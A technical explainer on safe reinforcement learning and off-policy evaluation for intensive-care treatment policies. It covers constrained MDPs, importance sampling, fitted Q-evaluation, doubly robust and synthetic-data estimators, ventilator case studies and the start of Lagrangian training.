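# Safe reinforcement learning and off-policy evaluation for deploying learned policies where errors are costly

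## The problem of judging a policy before it is used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. It produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm a policy does, both while it learns and once it is in use. Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how one policy would perform from records of decisions that people or machines made under another. Both apply when someone wants to use a learned policy but it would be too risky to find out whether it is bad by trying it. Intensive care is the most prominent medical example, and the same problem arises with self-driving cars, power grids and bus routes.

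### Why trial and error is not an option

People ordinarily judge a policy by running it and adding up the rewards, and improve it by trying variations. In a computer game, this takes only computing time. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) gives an idea of how many patients it could take in medicine. The paper turns the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into a simulator. Every four hours of simulated time, a program picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), until the patient survives or dies. Five standard learning algorithms needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients before their results settled, roughly 6 to 23 times the number of real patients behind the simulator. The quickest of the five ended with 79% of patients surviving, against 78% for doses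 picked at random. These counts exclude the search for good settings for each algorithm, which took further runs of 300,000 simulated patients each.

Judging a ventilator policy before it is used is no easier. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a policy set five controls, including the oxygen fraction, the breathing rate and the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath. This gives 13,440 possible combinations at each decision. Nobody could test even a small part of them on patients, and Yu and colleagues call such experiments ethically impermissible. *DeepEN* (2025), a project on tube feeding in intensive care, starts from the same problem, since a program would be exploring on real patients.

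A policy can be tested in a simulator before it is used. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on 98 "digital twins", computer models of the heart and lungs that they calibrated with data from real patients. But a good result in a simulator only shows that the policy works on the model. Choudhary and colleagues say outright that nobody should draw conclusions about treatment from theirs.

The other option is to use existing patient records, which hospitals have in quantity and which can sometimes yield quite specific recommendations. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock who already receive norepinephrine. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the learned strategy favoured starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 μg/kg/min,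 whereas clinicians had waited until 0.37. This is specific enough for a doctor to act on, but it is less clear that she should. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, recommends caution because the estimated gain in survival is larger than earlier evidence suggests. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so their results are compatible with no benefit.

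### The basic definitions

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six ingredients:

- a set of states $S$ (the situations);
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which say how likely state $s'$ is after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a distribution $d_0$ of starting states;
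- a reward $r(s,a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The description of a patient's state must therefore include everything in her history that still affects what happens next.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete record of states, actions and outcomes, such as one patient's stay. Under policy $\pi$ its probability is

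$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Whoever makes the decisions determines the $\pi$ terms in this product, while the patients and their disease determine $d_0$ and $T$. If two policies treat the same kind of patient, only the $\pi$ terms differ between them, which makes it possible to learn about one policy from records of the other. Importance weights rely on this property.

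The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it, with later rewards discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1, and the value of a policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

In ICU-Sepsis, the only reward is 1 for survival and there is no discount, so $J(\pi)$ is the share of patients who survive.

The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the one that produced the records. In medicine it is usually the combined habits of many clinicians, which nobody wrote down, so Choudhary and colleagues estimate it by counting how often clinicians gave each combination of doses in each state. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a new policy, called the candidate, from such fixed records without taking any action while learning. The baseline policy is the accepted practice that the candidate has to match or beat, and it is often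 the same as the behaviour policy.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) lists two gaps between an MDP and a hospital ward. First, patients change continuously, and clinicians measure and treat them at irregular times that depend on how ill they look. The transition term $T(s' \mid s,a)$ does not include elapsed time, so it does not distinguish a reading taken one hour after a dose from the same reading taken six hours after. Second, patients with identical readings may respond differently to the same drug, but a single policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ treats them alike. An estimate of a policy's value can therefore be wrong for the ward even if it is exact for the MDP.

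A more basic difficulty is that the records contain little evidence about treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Coverage is the extent to which the records contain the situations and actions that the candidate policy would produce. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how much a policy's measured value can depend on the way gaps in coverage are filled. ICU-Sepsis takes its transition probabilities from data only where clinicians used an action more than 20 times in a given state. That holds for 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and action, about one in eight, and the rest need an invented rule. By default, a rarely used action has the average effect of the common ones, and random dosing then has a value of 0.78, the same as the clinicians' own policy. The software also offers a rule under which any rarely used action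 kills the patient, which reduces the value of random dosing to 0.01. The clinicians' policy drops to 0.42, because nearly half of the stays it produces include at least one such action.

No analysis of the same records can show which number is right. Alif and colleagues prove that the fatal rule gives a lower limit whatever the truth is, since no outcome is worse than death. The averaging rule gives an upper limit only if rare treatments are no better than common ones, which is an assumption about medicine. Choudhary and colleagues reject the fatal rule as artificial. It surely is artificial as a forecast, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.78 shows how much uncertainty a single reported value may leave out.

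### A budget for harm

So far harm enters only as missing reward. The constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a separate tally. Each step incurs a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for every hour in which the pressure in a ventilated patient's lungs exceeds 30 cm of water, a common limit. $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, and the problem becomes

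$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B,$$

where $B$ is the budget. With several kinds of harm, each gets its own cost and its own budget. For records of finite length one can drop the discount and total up reward and cost over whole trajectories, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

Kushwaha and colleagues argue that if harm is subtracted from the reward as a penalty, somebody has to tune the penalty's weight, and an arbitrary weight does not ensure that harm stays within the limit. An explicit limit on harm is also stated in units that clinicians can debate. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds that a large negative reward is not enough for absolute clinical exclusions, because an optimiser can offset it with gains elsewhere.

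Checking a constraint against fixed records is harder for a policy than for an image classifier, which can be run over the stored images and its violations counted. A policy changes what happens next, so the recorded costs are those of the clinicians' decisions, and the candidate policy's costs would be different. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) conclude in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* that checking a budget is itself a problem of off-policy evaluation. Training under a budget from records alone therefore relies on an evaluation method throughout, and any errors in that method affect the training.

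### Four meanings of "safe"

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of bus routes with optional detours, notes that "safety" has several formal meanings and that separate lines of research have formed around them. Four of these meanings matter for deployment.

The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le B$ above requires costs to stay within budget on average. It limits the mean but not how the harm is distributed. A budget of one hour of excessive pressure per patient is met if every patient has one hour, or if one patient in fifty has fifty hours and the rest have none. The constraint also doesn't make each action safe, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Zhao therefore doubts that expected-cost limits are enough in clinical use, where a rare violation can be severe.

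*No worse than current practice, with high probability.* Brunskill (2018), in *Lecture 12*, of a Stanford course, writes this as

$$\Pr\big(J(\mathcal{A}(D)) \ge J(\pi_b)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ returns when it gets the records $D$, and the user picks the failure probability $\delta$. The probability here is over the draw of the records: by bad luck the recorded patients may make a poor policy look good. If a hundred hospitals each ran the same procedure on their own records with $\delta = 0.05$, one would expect at most five of them to end up with a policy worse than what they had. It does not follow that 95% of patients are better off. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, takes a certificate of this sort to be the minimum for a policy learned from hospital records.

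*Dangerous states avoided.* The limit $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ applies at every step rather than to an average. Kushwaha and colleagues give the maximum torque of a robot arm and the maximum dose of a drug as examples. Since such limits are hard to learn, designers often enforce them with a separate component, such as a shield that removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses. A softer version caps the probability of ever reaching a failure state. Unlike the per-step limit, this version fits the budget formula. If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state that ends the trajectory and 0 everywhere else, then without discounting $J_c(\pi)$ is the probability of failure.

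Brunskill compares two policies. One gives a reward of a billion with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing, for a mean of 1,000. The other gives 999 or 1,000 with equal chance, for a mean of 999.5. An algorithm that maximises the mean chooses the first, even though almost everyone who used that policy would get nothing. Risk aversion gives bad outcomes extra weight, so a policy with a slightly lower average can be preferred if its worst cases are milder. A common measure for this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

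A policy can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose a candidate policy saves thirty patients in a thousand who would otherwise have died, and kills ten who would have lived. It is better than current practice, and with enough records it would pass a test of whether it is better, but passing would not show that those ten deaths are acceptable.

### A two-dose example

A small example makes the later calculations easier to follow. Each patient gets two decisions, and each decision is between a standard dose and a high dose. In the records, clinicians chose the high dose with probability 0.2 each time. The candidate would choose it with probability 0.8 each time. At the end the patient has an outcome between 0 and 1, with 0 for the worst result and 1 for the best, and this outcome is the whole return. (The scale is no real restriction. Kang and colleagues put the returns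 of their bus policies on it by subtracting the lowest possible return and dividing by the range.)

| Doses | Probability in the records | Probability under the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| high, standard | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| standard, high | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| standard, standard | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Out of 1,000 recorded patients, about 40 will have had two high doses, whereas the candidate policy would give two high doses to 640 out of 1,000. Most of the evidence about the candidate therefore comes from those 40 patients, and the 640 who had two standard doses contribute very little.

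A budget can limit the average number of high doses per patient. The records average 0.4 and the candidate averages 1.6, so a budget of 1 rules the candidate out. A policy that picks the high dose half the time would just fit the budget, but it would still give two high doses to a quarter of its patients.

Unlike nearly all real records, the example gives every patient the same chance of a high dose. On a ward, sicker patients tend to get higher doses, sometimes for reasons that are never recorded in the chart.

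Suppose a hospital wants to use such a candidate to treat patients. Its analysts train the policy on part of the records, with a limit on harm, then estimate its return and harm using patients held out of training. Because the estimated return could be too high by chance, they compute a lower bound that the true value exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If that bound falls below the baseline, the hospital keeps its current practice. A candidate that passes still gets limits on its actions, so that no patient can receive a dose above a fixed maximum, whatever the policy proposes. The hospital can learn little more from the records at this point. In Zhao's account of the stages of evidence, the policy next runs silently, making recommendations that nobody acts on. It then enters limited use under clinicians who can overrule it, followed by a controlled trial. If the hospital adopts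 the policy after that, it keeps monitoring the results and stands ready to withdraw it, because patients, staffing and the standard of care change.

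## Estimating a new policy's results from another policy's records

Suppose the hospital in the two-dose example has 1,000 records and wants to know how patients would fare under the candidate policy. The average recorded outcome is a poor estimate, because 64% of the recorded patients had two standard doses and only 4% would under the candidate. Analysts can correct for this by changing how much each recorded outcome counts, or by learning from the records what tends to follow each action and calculating the candidate's results from that, and some estimators do both.

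### Importance sampling

Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by an importance weight, which is how much likelier the recorded series of actions is under the candidate than under the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the basic form. For $n$ trajectories with returns $G_i$ it is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

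The estimate uses the returns and the probability of each recorded action under both policies. It doesn't require a model of the disease, because the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio. If the behaviour probabilities are right, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated sets of records it would average to the true value.

In the two-dose example, a patient with two high doses has weight 0.64/0.04 = 16, a patient with one of each has weight 1, and a patient with two standard doses has weight 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625. Suppose the outcome averages 0.7 after two high doses, 0.6 after one and 0.5 after none. The candidate policy's true value is then 0.66, and the clinicians' is 0.54. If 40 of the 1,000 patients had two high doses, the formula returns 0.66. But that count varies by chance, and a difference of six in either direction would be ordinary. With 46 such patients the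 estimate is 0.73, and with 34 it is 0.59, even though the outcomes after each treatment are the same.

Weighted importance sampling removes most of this noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The estimate is now 0.66 in both cases. It also always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, while the ordinary estimate can fall outside it. However, the new estimate has some bias in small samples. With a single record, the weight cancels and the formula returns that patient's outcome, so on average it estimates the value of the clinicians' policy instead of the candidate's. The bias shrinks as the number of records grows.

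Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on actions taken after it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces the idea to work by Precup and colleagues in 2000, and *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) writes it, for one trajectory, as

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\, r_t, \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

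Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward by only the probability ratios up to that reward's step, which often lowers the variance. It does not help when the only reward comes at the end, as when the outcome is survival.

The per-decision formula can help with estimating harm, though, because costs often accumulate over several steps. Replacing $r$ with $c$ in any estimator here makes it estimate $J_c(\pi)$ instead of $J(\pi)$. If the cost is the number of high doses, the true average under the candidate is 1.6, and both the ordinary and the per-decision formula give that value on average. With 1,000 records, however, the standard error is about 0.20 for the ordinary formula and 0.13 for the per-decision one.

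### How much the records are worth

The effective sample size puts a number on the damage that uneven weights do. Analysts calculate it as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]},$$

where the approximation holds because the weights average 1. In the two-dose example the mean squared weight is 0.04 × 256 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.0039, or 10.56, so 1,000 records are worth about 95 equally weighted ones.

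The loss of precision would be tolerable if treatment stopped after two doses, but each decision multiplies the mean squared importance weight by 3.25, so after ten decisions it is about 131,000. A thousand records then have an effective sample size below one, because few recorded patients were treated as the candidate policy would treat them. Under that policy, 88% of patients would get at least seven high doses out of ten, but the expected number of such patients among 1,000 records is 0.9. Weighted importance sampling does not solve this problem, since its estimate mostly reflects the outcomes of the few patients with the largest weights.

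The effective sample size computed from the data can also be misleading. It is never below one, and it is higher when the data are missing the rare trajectories with very large weights, even though that is when the estimate is worst.

If a more cautious candidate chose the high dose with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the mean squared weight after ten decisions would be only 1.83, and the same 1,000 records would be worth about 545. According to Jiang and Xie, if no action is more than $C$ times likelier under the candidate than under the behaviour policy, the number of records needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^H$ for $H$ decisions. $C^H$ stays moderate only if $C$ exceeds 1 by no more than about $1/H$, so for long treatments the method suits candidates that stay close to current practice.

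They also give an example in which this growth is unnecessary. A process has two actions and a single state, to which it always returns, and the recorded actions were chosen at random. A modest number of records shows what each action yields, which is enough to value any policy. Importance sampling still needs exponentially many records to value a policy that always picks the same action, because it can use only the series in which every action matches that policy.

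### Fitted Q-evaluation

The alternative is to predict returns step by step. The function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi)\big],$$

where $Q(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s'$. Fitted Q-evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue put forward in their work on learning under constraints, turns this equation into a series of regressions. It starts from some guess $f_0$ and repeatedly fits

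$$f_k = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi)\big)^2$$

to the recorded steps. The average of the final $f(s_0,\pi)$ over patients' starting states is the estimate of $J(\pi)$. The method needs the recorded steps, the candidate's action probabilities and a family of functions to fit. It doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities at all.

Its advantage comes from the Markov assumption. In the two-dose records, only 40 patients had two high doses, but 200 had a high dose at the second decision. If a patient's state at that point captures everything relevant in her history, all 200 help estimate the effect of a second high dose. The records then have to cover only individual state-action pairs. The error bounds that Jiang and Xie derive for a closely related method replace the exponential factor $C^H$ with the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs,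 of how often a pair occurs under the candidate policy to how often it occurs in the records.

The fitting can make the procedure diverge. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this can happen even with unlimited data, exact regression and a family of functions that contains the right answer. In a two-state example, every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The fitted function must have the form $\theta$ in the first state and $2\theta$ in the second, which is correct for $\theta = 0$. If both states are equally common in the data, each regression gives $\theta_k = 1.2\,\gamma\,\theta_{k-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a starting guess of 1 grows to more than 5,000 after fifty rounds.

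Ruling this out requires a family of functions that can represent the regression target in every round, a condition called Bellman completeness. Choosing a richer family, the usual response to a poor fit, can make violations of this condition worse. The method is also hard to tune, because tuning would require knowing the true values. Where the records contain no examples of an action, the regression still produces an estimate, but it is pure extrapolation.

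### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted $\hat Q$ and uses importance weights to correct its errors. Working backwards from the end of each trajectory, it calculates

$$\hat V_t = \hat Q(s_t,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

and the average of $\hat V_0$ is the estimate. The bracket is the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. If the predictions are good, the gaps are small and the weights have little to multiply. If the predictions are bad but the behaviour probabilities are right, the correction removes the bias.

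A doubly robust estimate is right on average, at least in large samples, if either the importance weights or the outcome predictions are right. In hospital data both are usually somewhat wrong, so this guarantee doesn't hold. Because the estimate still uses the weights, it can be far noisier than importance sampling alone when the weights are huge and the predictions are poor.

### Weighting states instead of trajectories

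State-weighting methods, also known as marginalised importance sampling, use the Markov assumption and keep the idea of reweighting. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the candidate would spend in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $d^D(s,a)$ the share of such steps in the records. Then

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(s,a)\, r(s,a)\big], \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

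Each recorded step has one weight, with no product over the trajectory. If the doses in the dosing example did not affect which states patients reached, each step would have weight 4 or 0.25, and 1,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 308 at the tenth decision, just as at the first.

Nobody has observed $d^\pi$, so the methods find the weights from a balance condition that the time the candidate spends in a state must equal the share of patients who start there plus the flow of patients who arrive from other states. With many states, this again requires fitted functions. In Jiang and Xie's account, such a method gives accurate estimates if one class of functions contains the true weights and another contains the true $Q^\pi$. Bellman completeness is no longer necessary, but the two new requirements are no easier to check. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance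 Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that fitted weights may violate the balance condition on new data, and tests a correction for four current methods in 960 paired comparisons on simulated robots.

### What has to be true of the records

All these estimates need coverage, which means the behaviour policy must sometimes have chosen each action the candidate might choose in the same situation. A lack of coverage is easy to miss. If the clinicians had never given two high doses in a row, no record would show the treatment that 64% of the candidate's patients would get. Ordinary importance sampling would in effect give all of them an outcome of zero, and weighted importance sampling would estimate everyone's results from the other 36%. The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1, and here it would be 0.36. Steier recommends estimating coverage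 first and not deploying the policy when coverage is poor.

The weights also depend on the behaviour policy's probabilities, which analysts of hospital records have to estimate, and small errors in these estimates compound over a series of decisions. If analysts put the chance of a high dose at 0.25 when it was really 0.2, the weight for two high doses drops from 16 to about 10, and the weight for ten in a row falls by 89%. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) follows the common practice of training a model to imitate the clinicians and mixing in 5% of uniformly random choice. The mixing prevents division by nearly zero, but it also assigns a positive estimated probability to treatments that clinicians never used.

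Finally, the recorded state must include everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Otherwise, the drug's estimated effect will partly reflect the clinicians' reasons for giving it. Fitted Q-evaluation and state weighting also need the Markov assumption, but importance sampling does not if the behaviour probabilities account for whatever history the clinicians relied on.

### Why the learner's own predictions will not do

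Many learning algorithms already contain a $Q$ function that could be used to estimate the candidate policy's value, but this estimate can be unreliable because the algorithm used the same predictions to choose its actions. Jiang and Xie describe the simplest case, in which a learner estimates the average reward of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The learner may pick an option whose few samples happened to give high rewards, even if a better option has plenty of data.

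Suppose each of 25 dose combinations gives patients a 78% chance of survival and has 20 recorded patients. On average, the highest recorded survival rate among the combinations will be about 94%. A learner would choose that combination and predict 94% survival, but the expected survival rate for the next patients to receive it would still be 78%. In a sequence of decisions, the learner also uses the inflated predictions for later steps as targets for earlier ones.

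Evaluating the policy on patients whose records had no part in choosing it avoids this bias, because the luck that made an option look good in the training records does not carry over to new ones. This works only if analysts don't also use the held-out records to choose a policy. If they try fifty candidates on those records and keep the one with the highest estimate, they have again selected partly for luck, and that estimate will tend to be too high.

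### How the estimators compare

Simulations, where the true value is known, show that an estimator can be consistently wrong when there are few records. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests three evaluators, SAVE, LFQ and GD, on 20 to 50 trajectories. On a ten-dimensional problem with the shortest trajectories, increasing their number from 20 to 50 cut the typical error of SAVE from 0.46 to 0.13 and of GD from 0.17 to 0.07, but the error of LFQ stayed at 0.17. Almost all of LFQ's error was bias, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or less between runs, so repeating the analysis on fresh data would have given nearly the same wrong answer. With 100 dimensions and 20 trajectories, its bias changed sign and rose to 0.73.

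Since no estimator is best everywhere, some medical studies report several. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* cross-checks four: simulation in a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Disagreement among them is informative, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doubly robust estimate reuses the fitted $Q$ and the importance weights, and all four rely on the same records.

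### Adding synthetic patients

If records of the candidate policy's treatments are scarce, a generative model trained on the real records could produce more. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when this is done naively and gives two methods for doing it properly, one for the average over all patients and one for patients who start in a given state.

The method for the average, DR-PPI, splits the real records in two. It trains a generative model on one half and simulates $N$ trajectories $\tilde\tau_i$ under the candidate. The other half, $D_2$, supplies a correction:

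$$\hat V_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\tilde\tau_i) + \frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{j\in D_2}\Big(w_j\, G(\tau_j) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G(\tilde\tau_{j,m})\Big).$$

Here $G$ is the return, and the $\tilde\tau_{j,m}$ are $M$ simulated trajectories that start in the same state as the real patient $j$. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the two results. The model's bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels on average, leaving the importance-sampling estimate. The synthetic patients can therefore reduce the noise, but the validity of the interval still depends on the weights and on having enough real records.

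Mandyam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated warehouse, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and real records of potassium treatment from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients in Boston. In the potassium test, they used data from patients on lower doses as the records and treated patients on higher doses as following the candidate policy. The higher-dose patients' actual results gave that policy's true value. The table gives the lengths of the 95% intervals, with an asterisk where the interval missed the true value.

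| Setting | True value | Importance sampling | With synthetic data added naively | Doubly robust | DR-PPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | −428.51 | 1,930 | 55* | 2,744 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.58 | 0.008* | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,975.75 | 281.9 | 151.9* | 5.5 × 10³¹ | 281.8 |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 1.19 | 0.008* | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1.19 |

Naively mixing in synthetic data gave short intervals that were wrong in all four settings. The doubly robust intervals became very wide in two settings where the learner found no accurate $Q$ function. DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of repeated runs.

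However, its gain over plain importance sampling is modest. The interval is about a quarter shorter in the sepsis simulator and practically the same length elsewhere. For potassium, it runs from 0.29 to 1.48, or from less than half the true value to almost twice it. The paper suggests using whichever valid interval is narrower. This is sensible in practice, but choosing after seeing both weakens the guarantee, because two 95% intervals are only guaranteed to both contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

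For a given starting state, CP-Gen averages the simulated returns from that state and adds a band for the model's error. To find the band, it pairs real trajectories with simulated ones, records the differences in return, and reweights these differences to reflect the candidate policy. This is a form of conformal prediction, which builds intervals from a model's errors on held-out cases. Since hardly any two patients start in the same state, CP-Gen averages the weights over pairs with similar starting states and similar differences. The true coverage can therefore fall short of the target. It was 92% in both the sepsis simulator and HalfCheetah, against a target of 95%. The theoretical bound on the shortfall worsens quickly as the number of variables grows. With the potassium data's 20 variables, halving the radius that counts as "similar" multiplies one term of the bound by about a billion.

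Both methods assume accurate behaviour probabilities, and Mandyam and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters. In the warehouse, which has 11 equally likely actions and 20 decisions, they raised five of the assumed probabilities by a fixed amount and lowered five others.

| Error in each probability (true value 0.091) | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
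| 0.005 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 72% |

They conclude that the methods tolerate small errors, but they call an error of 0.03, a third of the true probability, very large. An error of that size seems plausible for a model that has to estimate how dozens of clinicians dosed a drug.

To keep the intervals finite, the paper also sometimes caps the weights at a level proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and its theory leaves out the bias this causes. With 1,000 records, a cap of $\sqrt{n}$ would be about 32. That cap would not affect the two-dose example, but with ten decisions, a patient with eight high doses would have a weight of about 32 instead of 4,096.

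### Matching patients on ventilators

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, simulate patients without a neural network. They use 10,739 periods of ventilation from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same database, in steps of four hours and for at most 72 hours. To predict a patient's next state after a given ventilator setting, they average what happened next to similar recorded patients on similar settings:

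$$\hat s' = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, s'_i}{\sum_i K_i + \lambda}.$$

The weight $K_i$ is large when recorded step $i$ closely matches the patient's state, the ventilator setting and a risk score from the start of ventilation, and it is zero beyond a set distance. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the denominator positive. The candidate policy then picks a setting for the predicted state, and the calculation repeats until the simulated stay is as long as the real one.

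A doctor can trace each prediction to the patients it came from, and the simulated stays provide several counts at once, including one for harm. Lee and colleagues count a step as aggressive if the volume of each breath is at least 10 mL per kg of body weight or the oxygen fraction is at least 0.6. Their candidate policies are neural networks and small decision trees, each trained with and without a penalty for aggressive settings.

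| Policy | Steps with high volume | Steps with high oxygen | Stays ending with blood oxygen of 95% or more | Average change in blood oxygen in the other stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of clinicians | 24.2% | 25.6% | 98.1% | −0.47 |
| Network, no penalty | 15.6% | 37.7% | 99.0% | 0.04 |
| Network, penalty | 0.8% | 11.8% | 99.9% | 0.63 |
| Tree of depth 5, no penalty | 0.9% | 99.3% | 100% | none |
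| Tree of depth 5, penalty | 0% | 0% | 99.7% | −1.87 |

A single reward figure would have hidden the fact that the unpenalised tree gives high oxygen nearly all the time. But the last column is much less reliable than it looks. For the penalised network, it covers only 0.13% of stays, which is about 14 patients if the simulation used all the records and about three if it used only the fifth held out for testing. Each policy's average is also taken over a different set of patients.

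The simulated stays may also be unreliable. Predictions of blood oxygen were off by an average of 1.56 percentage points per step, more than most of the differences in the table. Averaging over similar patients also smooths out sudden deteriorations, so the simulated stays probably include fewer crises than real ones. And if no recorded patient is close enough, every $K_i$ is zero and the formula returns zero, with no warning that it had no similar records to use.

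Lee and colleagues also ran weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation on the same policies, and the rankings differed. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the networks above the trees, importance sampling rated the unpenalised network particularly poor, and matching ranked the policies with penalties higher. Lee and colleagues consider their own method's ranking closer to clinical intuition. They may well be right, but there is no true value to compare it with. Fitted Q-evaluation may have ranked the networks higher because they really are better, or because it shares some of their errors, since both learn a $Q$ function by regression on the same kind of data.

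## Training a policy under cost limits on recorded data

A method that estimates the value of a fixed policy from recorded data can also guide the search for a better one. The goal is to find a policy with a high return $J(\pi)$ and a cost $J_c(\pi)$ within the budget $B$, using only the recorded data to evaluate each candidate. A common approach is to subtract a weighted cost from the return and adjust the weight until the estimated cost fits the budget.

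### Finding the price of harm

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit on cost with a charge:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - B\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. At a fixed price this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, so the method alternates between training and repricing:

1. Train a policy on the records with the reward $r - \lambda c$.
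2. Estimate the cost $\hat J_c$ of that policy.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - B)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new price.

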